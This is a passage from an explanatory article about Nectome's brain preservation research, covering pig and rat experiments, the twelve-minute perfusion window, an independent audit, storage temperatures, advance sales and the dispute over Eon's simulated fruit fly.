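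Her account of the company's aim was also selective. From the start, the pitch had included both preserving memory and recreating a mind, and in 2019 Y Combinator's website still described Nectome as a way to "bring you back in the future". She now described the Portland preservation as research to improve brain banking, while MIT Technology Review had reported it as a trial run for the commercial service. It was probably both, since she had called it a brain banking project in her talk before the bad publicity.

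### Testing whether memories survive

The new emphasis at least gave Song something to test. In her talk, she had proposed training five mice to fear something, leaving five untrained, and preserving all ten brains. Someone who didn't know which mice had been trained would then try to sort the brains into the two groups. If they could do it reliably, the preserved tissue must still hold a trace of the training, even if nobody could read the memory itself.

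By 2019 she was working on a simpler version with *C. elegans* worms in a small laboratory in South San Francisco. The worms reverse when someone taps the side of their dish, but they learn to ignore the taps after two training sessions. The first session consists of one tap a minute for 20 minutes. Song planned to identify the molecules that changed as the worms learned, then check whether glutaraldehyde kept them in place. She cautioned that success in worms wouldn't show that "everything works".

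Alan Jasanoff, an MIT neuroscientist, told Begley there was "a decent chance" that a technique like hers could preserve most of what matters for memory, though he doubted anyone could extract its meaning. Richard Brown of Dalhousie University, whose work Song cited in her support, said it was impossible to find memory in dead neurons. Hayworth put the chance that preservation would lead to revival at "slim but not zero". He gave Ford a figure of 99% only for the chance that enough information survives.

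Nectome also tried to repair its reputation. It recruited Anders Sandberg, a philosopher and computational neuroscientist at Oxford, to assemble an ethics board. The board was to consider questions such as how customers could give informed consent and what to do if a government demanded access to someone's preserved memories. The company also hired Jessica Radley as chief of staff and software engineer, and she held informal meetings with researchers at the Society for Neuroscience's annual conference.

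With Radley, Nectome had three employees. McCanna left around 2020 and later became chief operating officer of Immunefi, a cryptocurrency security company. Radley also left during the pandemic but later returned to lead the company. Their departures left Song working alone. In 2020 she moved from California to Oregon, where medical aid in dying is legal.

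## The protocol for use after death, and her role today

Medical aid in dying legally allows a terminally ill person to obtain a prescription to end their life. Oregon opens it to people from other states and countries, but even there nobody may start preserving a person until a clinician has declared legal death. Song's prize-winning method starts while the heart is still beating, so she could either campaign for an exception in the law or make the method work after the heart had stopped. She chose to adapt the method, and writes in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* that creating it took her nine months and adapting it took nine years.

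### From two hours to twelve minutes

She first thought she might have two hours after a person's death to preserve the brain. In that case, hospices across the country could have offered preservation, and people could have died in their own time. She gave up that hope after working on human brains.

The best of them belonged to a 46-year-old man with the nerve disease ALS, who used medical aid in dying and donated his body to research. Song began perfusing it 90 minutes after his death, much sooner than most cryonics teams manage. Some regions of the brain took up no fluid. Even in a region that did, the electron microscope showed swelling around the capillaries and blurred tissue between the cells. Hayworth looked at the images and didn't think anyone could trace the connections. Song believes this is the best-preserved whole human brain in the world, and she says the damage scares her.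 None of the other human brains she preserved after an appreciable delay was traceable either.

Blood vessels start to close once the blood stops moving. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026), a review of the problem, lists several causes: material blocks the vessels, the cells around them swell, cells in the vessel walls contract, and eventually the walls break down. The pump can then run for hours without fluid reaching the tissue beyond the blockage. Researchers in other fields have tried many remedies, but each could harm the tissue it is meant to save.

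From experiments on rats, Song settled on twelve minutes as the ischaemic window, the time after circulation stops in which the whole brain can still be perfused. In the comments on Song (2026), *Less Dead*, her post presenting the new protocol, she explained that half the brain won't take up fluid after 16 minutes. After 12 it perfuses well, and the images show signs of stress that don't prevent tracing. She had also tried hundreds of small changes to the chemistry, such as using 1% glutaraldehyde instead of 4%, but most made no visible difference, unlike the time without circulation and the concentration of dissolved substances in the carrier fluid.

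One reader, who has argued with Song about preservation standards for years, doubted that any change in the vessels makes perfusion impossible after a fixed time. They pointed out that researchers have revived animals after as long as 30 minutes without blood flow to the brain, and suspected that much depends on the equipment and the individual. Song gives a range of 7 to 15 minutes, depending on how one measures it. The review also describes a gradual decline, so twelve minutes is better understood as a cautious working limit than as a biological constant. This limit also applies only after what Song calls a quick respiratory death. If circulation fails slowly, parts of the brain may be damaged before the twelve minutes begin.

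### The pig experiments

A rat experiment can show how much time a surgeon has, but opening the chest and placing the tubes takes much longer in a large animal. In 2021, Song and two assistants took 22 minutes to do this on a pig, almost twice the limit. They practised on carcasses until they could finish in less than ten minutes. Her record is now four and a half minutes, though about seven is probably more typical.

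In March 2026 Song, Nectome's chief scientist Borys Wróbel and their colleagues posted the pig results as a preprint. Its abstract appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*. The team chose pigs because a pig's heart, blood vessels and brain resemble a human's, and checked the tissue with light microscopy and three-dimensional electron microscopy. They report that the protocol preserves whole brains so that the connections between neurons can be traced, if the surgeon starts washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, which is about two minutes longer than Nectome's twelve-minute rule allows.

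New Scientist's *Huge leap for brain preservation* (2026) reports that the team put a tube into the heart roughly ten minutes after it stopped, flushed out the blood, and pumped in fixative and cryoprotectant. In early attempts, perfusion began after around 18 minutes and the cells were visibly damaged. When the team cut the delay to just under 14 minutes, samples from the brain's outermost layer showed excellent preservation of neurons and synapses. According to a picture credit in Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026), Hayworth imaged tissue from the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. Song has also published a light microscope image of the cerebellum in which a large area looks well preserved.

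The most detailed public criticism came from another reader of *Less Dead*, who counted only five pigs in the preprint. By the reader's account, the first two preservations failed because someone had placed a tube incorrectly, and the next three succeeded, the last after a gap of 14 minutes. The reader called this a cool proof of concept but thought Nectome had claimed too much from a tiny sample without quantitative data, and said the company had an obvious financial interest in the result.

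If the count is right, and if the two failures were the 18-minute attempts in New Scientist, the preprint is weak evidence for the exact length of the window. The failed brains had both a longer delay and a badly placed tube, so nobody can tell how much of the damage the delay caused. A single animal at 14 minutes can show that success is possible at that point, but not that it is likely. The rat experiments make a limit of roughly this length more believable. The three successes also suggest that Song can get good preservation in a large animal after its heart has stopped, which she had not shown when she won the prizes.

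The pig experiments don't show whether she can do it in a dying person, because the pigs were young and healthy and didn't die the way a person using medical aid in dying would. A client will be terminally ill, probably old, and may have narrowed arteries or a brain already damaged by disease. The 90-minute case doesn't show it either, because the procedure started far too late.

### Critch's test

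Nectome answered the critical reader by pointing to outside reviews of its work. The main new one came from Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds projects meant to protect the long-term future. Critch was deciding whether to support Nectome, and he and Song agreed that he would watch a preservation, take the samples to a microscopy laboratory himself, and ask a neuroscientist he chose to judge them. If the quality fell short, he would tell the fund.

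Critch went to Nectome's laboratory in Vancouver, Washington, and watched Song simulate medical aid in dying on a rat. She waited five minutes after its heart stopped, to represent the time surgery on a pig or a human would take. The washout, fixation and slow loading of cryoprotectant then took nine hours. Song cut the brain in half and left one hemisphere in cold storage at −32 °C and the other in an oven at 60 °C overnight. The next day they sliced both hemispheres, and Critch used a quantum random number generator to pick four slices from each.

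The electron microscopy centre at Berkeley prepared and imaged the slices. After consulting several neuroscientists, Critch concluded that the brain was traceable and that the hot and cold halves were almost equally well preserved. He recommended an investment of $550,000, which Nectome has received.

This was a good test of honesty, because Critch saw the whole procedure and the slices were chosen at random, so Song could not pick the best ones. It was a less demanding test of the protocol, because it used one small brain and a delay of less than half the permitted time. Song waited out the delay, so nobody had to operate under time pressure. The two sample images she published from it are flat sections, while the prize judges had followed nerve fibres through three-dimensional stacks.

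### Storage without a glass

The oven was for testing a second change, warmer storage. For the prizes, Song turned the brain into a glass at −135 °C, but Nectome plans to store people at −32 °C. At that temperature the cryoprotectant still keeps ice from forming, but the tissue doesn't become a glass, so its chemistry slows down but doesn't stop.

Song has practical reasons for choosing −32 °C. Storage at around −122 °C would cost roughly ten times as much, and a body preserved by her method would shatter at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Temperatures between −32 °C and −122 °C are risky too. She says a day at −90 °C would do more harm than a day at 50 °C. An ordinary commercial freezer can hold −32 °C, and if it breaks, the fixed tissue should tolerate weeks at room temperature.

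In the preprint, she and her colleagues expect brains stored this way to last "even for thousands of years". Future Timeline reports their estimate, calculated from chemistry, that key molecules might degrade by as little as 0.1% in about 6,000 years at −35 °C. Song and Dever use the rule of thumb that each drop of 10 °C halves the speed of reactions, so twelve hours in the oven ages tissue about as much as ten months at −32 °C. The heated hemisphere showed no visible deterioration, so the true limit could be far longer, but the experiment simulates less than a year of storage.

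### How good is good enough?

Song's strongest claim in *Less Dead* is that Nectome has "the evidence to say that we preserve all the information" that revival would need. She bases this on the standard that a preservation is acceptable if it keeps almost all the brain's biomolecules in place and leaves the connectome traceable. Her reason for the standard is that current neuroscience implies such a brain still holds the person's long-term memories.

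She told the reader who disputed the time limit that she wouldn't be very surprised if even a brain frozen without cryoprotectant, which falls below this standard, kept enough information to reconstruct everything. But she wants anyone who offers a lower standard to first produce the neuroscience that justifies it. She would also like families to be able to sue a preservationist for malpractice if the chemicals failed to reach a region the size of a dime.

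The reader agreed that planned preservation with fixation gives the best quality available, but objected to using traceability as the standard. In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is something doctors can measure now, such as blood pressure, in place of a later outcome they care about. Traceability is a surrogate for revival, and nobody has been able to check whether it predicts revival. Like McKenzie and colleagues, the reader thought that an untraceable brain may still hold the information, and suggested that future researchers might use the unique mix of molecules in each cell to work out which broken pieces belong together.

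Song's rule is still safer for a company that charges for preservation, but the reader's point weakens her claim to have evidence about "all the information". Another reader asked Song for the strongest arguments that her method wouldn't work. A colleague replied that Song was excited by the question and needed a block of time to answer it. Readers sent several reminders, and a second reply said she was needed in the laboratory, but no answer appeared in the thread.

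### The offer of March 2026

Nectome began selling preservations in advance that month. The list price is $250,000, but early buyers could pay $100,000. They could also pay $20,000 for a card that gives a growing discount, which covers the whole price after ten years. Buyers can transfer either one. A terminally ill client would arrange medical aid in dying through an independent doctor, then come to Oregon with their family for a few days. Nectome's surgeons would begin once it was legal. The company preserves the whole body, and the family could hold an open-casket funeral before the body goes into cold storage. Nectome doesn't respond to sudden deaths, and Song advises members of other cryonics organizations to keep their membership for emergencies.

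Much of this did not yet exist when sales opened. Nectome still had to find a site for its preservation centre and set up the separate non-profit that would look after the bodies. The company intends to invest 100 times the yearly cost of storage for each client. It estimated a 75% chance of being ready for clients by July 2026 and a 90% chance by December. In May, Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) still described the move to humans as a plan. The first paying customer Nectome prepared for was a dog owner.

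Hayworth's 2018 letter asked for published tests of the full procedure before anyone offered it to patients. The Brain Preservation Foundation has since turned that idea into a draft accreditation scheme, which Zeleznikow-Johnston (2025) sets out in *Setting standards for brain preservation quality*. A provider would first have to get consistent results in several animals or donated bodies. It would then register each patient in advance and check each brain with a scan and small biopsies, much as Hayworth had proposed. The Foundation would publish the results, including failures. It has no legal power over providers, so participation would be voluntary.

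Song hoped to win full accreditation in 2026, and Nectome has promised to publish its success rate. She has asked Hayworth to be heavily involved. He is well qualified and has been willing to criticize her in public, but he has also followed her work for a decade and imaged tissue for the preprint. It would be more convincing to have other laboratories examine some of the biopsies.

The sales put Nectome in an awkward position, because it now has a financial stake in the protocol being good enough. Taking advance payment is still different from operating on someone, and the checks on each client could expose a bad result, but only after the client had died.

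### Song, Radley and Eon

Song is no longer Nectome's chief executive. Jessica Radley held that post by the spring of 2026, and she and Song were the only two board members. The Foresight Institute's profile and Y Combinator's company page list Song as CEO but are probably out of date. Song still calls Nectome "my company", leads its laboratory work, and is its main public voice on the science.

She also helped found Eon Systems, a brain emulation company led by Michael Andregg, and describes herself as one of its advisers. In early 2026 Eon released a video of a simulated fruit fly that it presented as an upload. The announcement led some readers of *Less Dead* to wonder whether Nectome's claims were inflated as well.

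The simulation builds on a model that Philip Shiu, who later joined Eon, published in *Nature* in 2024. The model uses the fly's connectome but replaces each neuron with a very simple unit that adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Eon connected this model to a virtual body and surroundings. When the fly turns, the view from its simulated eyes changes, and the brain model's activity steers the body.

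The dispute was over how much of the virtual fly's behavior the brain model produced. Eon advertised "No hand-coded behaviors" on its website. One reader found that the movements for walking and grooming came from a separate project that models fly bodies, and called the claim basically false. Another pointed out that the virtual body could already walk with no brain model attached. Hayworth also criticized the announcement publicly.

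Song replied that the fly was a "partial upload". She compared the simulated brain to a person controlling a video game character, because the brain chooses roughly where to go and other software moves the legs. She thought Hayworth was a little harsh to judge a short post as if it were a scientific paper, and blamed much of the confusion on social media and the usual hype around science. She described the simulation clearly and candidly, but her defence of the publicity was weaker, since the most misleading sentence was on Eon's own front page. Nectome had got into similar trouble in 2018 over a home page about backing up minds.

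### Uploading, memory and AI

Song considers the fly weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate and that the shape of the connectome reveals much of the detail a simulation needs. She says that if such a crude model had produced nothing like a fly's behaviour, she would have leaned slightly more towards thinking that uploading needs subtle chemical information that an electron microscope can't show. Her inference is reasonable for the behaviour that Shiu's model produced by itself, but the borrowed walking movements don't support it. The fly also provides no evidence about whether a preserved brain keeps its memories. One of the critics suggested testing that by teaching a living fly something difficult, uploading that same fly, and seeing whether the upload remembers.

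She expects "very impressive uploading results" within a decade. If those uploads start from brains fixed with aldehydes, they would show that fixation keeps the information in a brain, including the brains of customers who don't want to be uploaded. She thinks between 0.1% and 1% of people would then seriously consider preservation, and she hopes it will become part of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. She also expected Nectome to be preserving thousands of people a year within a few years, which looks very optimistic for a company that had not yet preserved its first client. One reader who had turned down a chance to invest in Nectome called her revenue forecasts wildly optimistic.

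Nectome is officially neutral about how revival might work. Clients can refuse uploading, or agree to it only after a thousand other people have tried it and liked it. Wróbel says the chemical reactions of fixation are reversible in principle, but bringing a fixed body back to life would probably take technology as advanced as that needed to repair the damage from ordinary cryonics. João Pedro de Magalhães of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that even a perfect copy of his mind would be a different entity.

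Song thinks it is probably possible to reconstruct someone from the brain alone, but she isn't 95% sure, so Nectome keeps the body too. She had once thought of the spinal cord as a bundle of cables, and was struck by how many synapses it contains. She also doubts that preserving every synapse preserves every memory in the ordinary sense. Her example is an old couple who tell a story together, with one supplying the name that the other always forgets. If only one of them reaches the future, part of the story is lost. This is one reason she wants preservation to become a common tradition, so that people can arrive with their families and friends.

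In *Less Dead* she promised a later post on why preservation makes sense even if advanced AI arrives soon. Some readers thought it might not, including a 21-year-old who expected that if AI went well, new medicine would probably make preservation unnecessary. Nectome's short answer is that many people who expect this have parents or grandparents who could die first. Other readers feared that a hostile AI or government might revive preserved people to make them suffer. Nectome lets clients choose in advance whether, if it is about to lose control of their bodies, it should cremate them or try to keep them preserved in someone else's care. That choice helps only if Nectome recognizes the danger in time to act.
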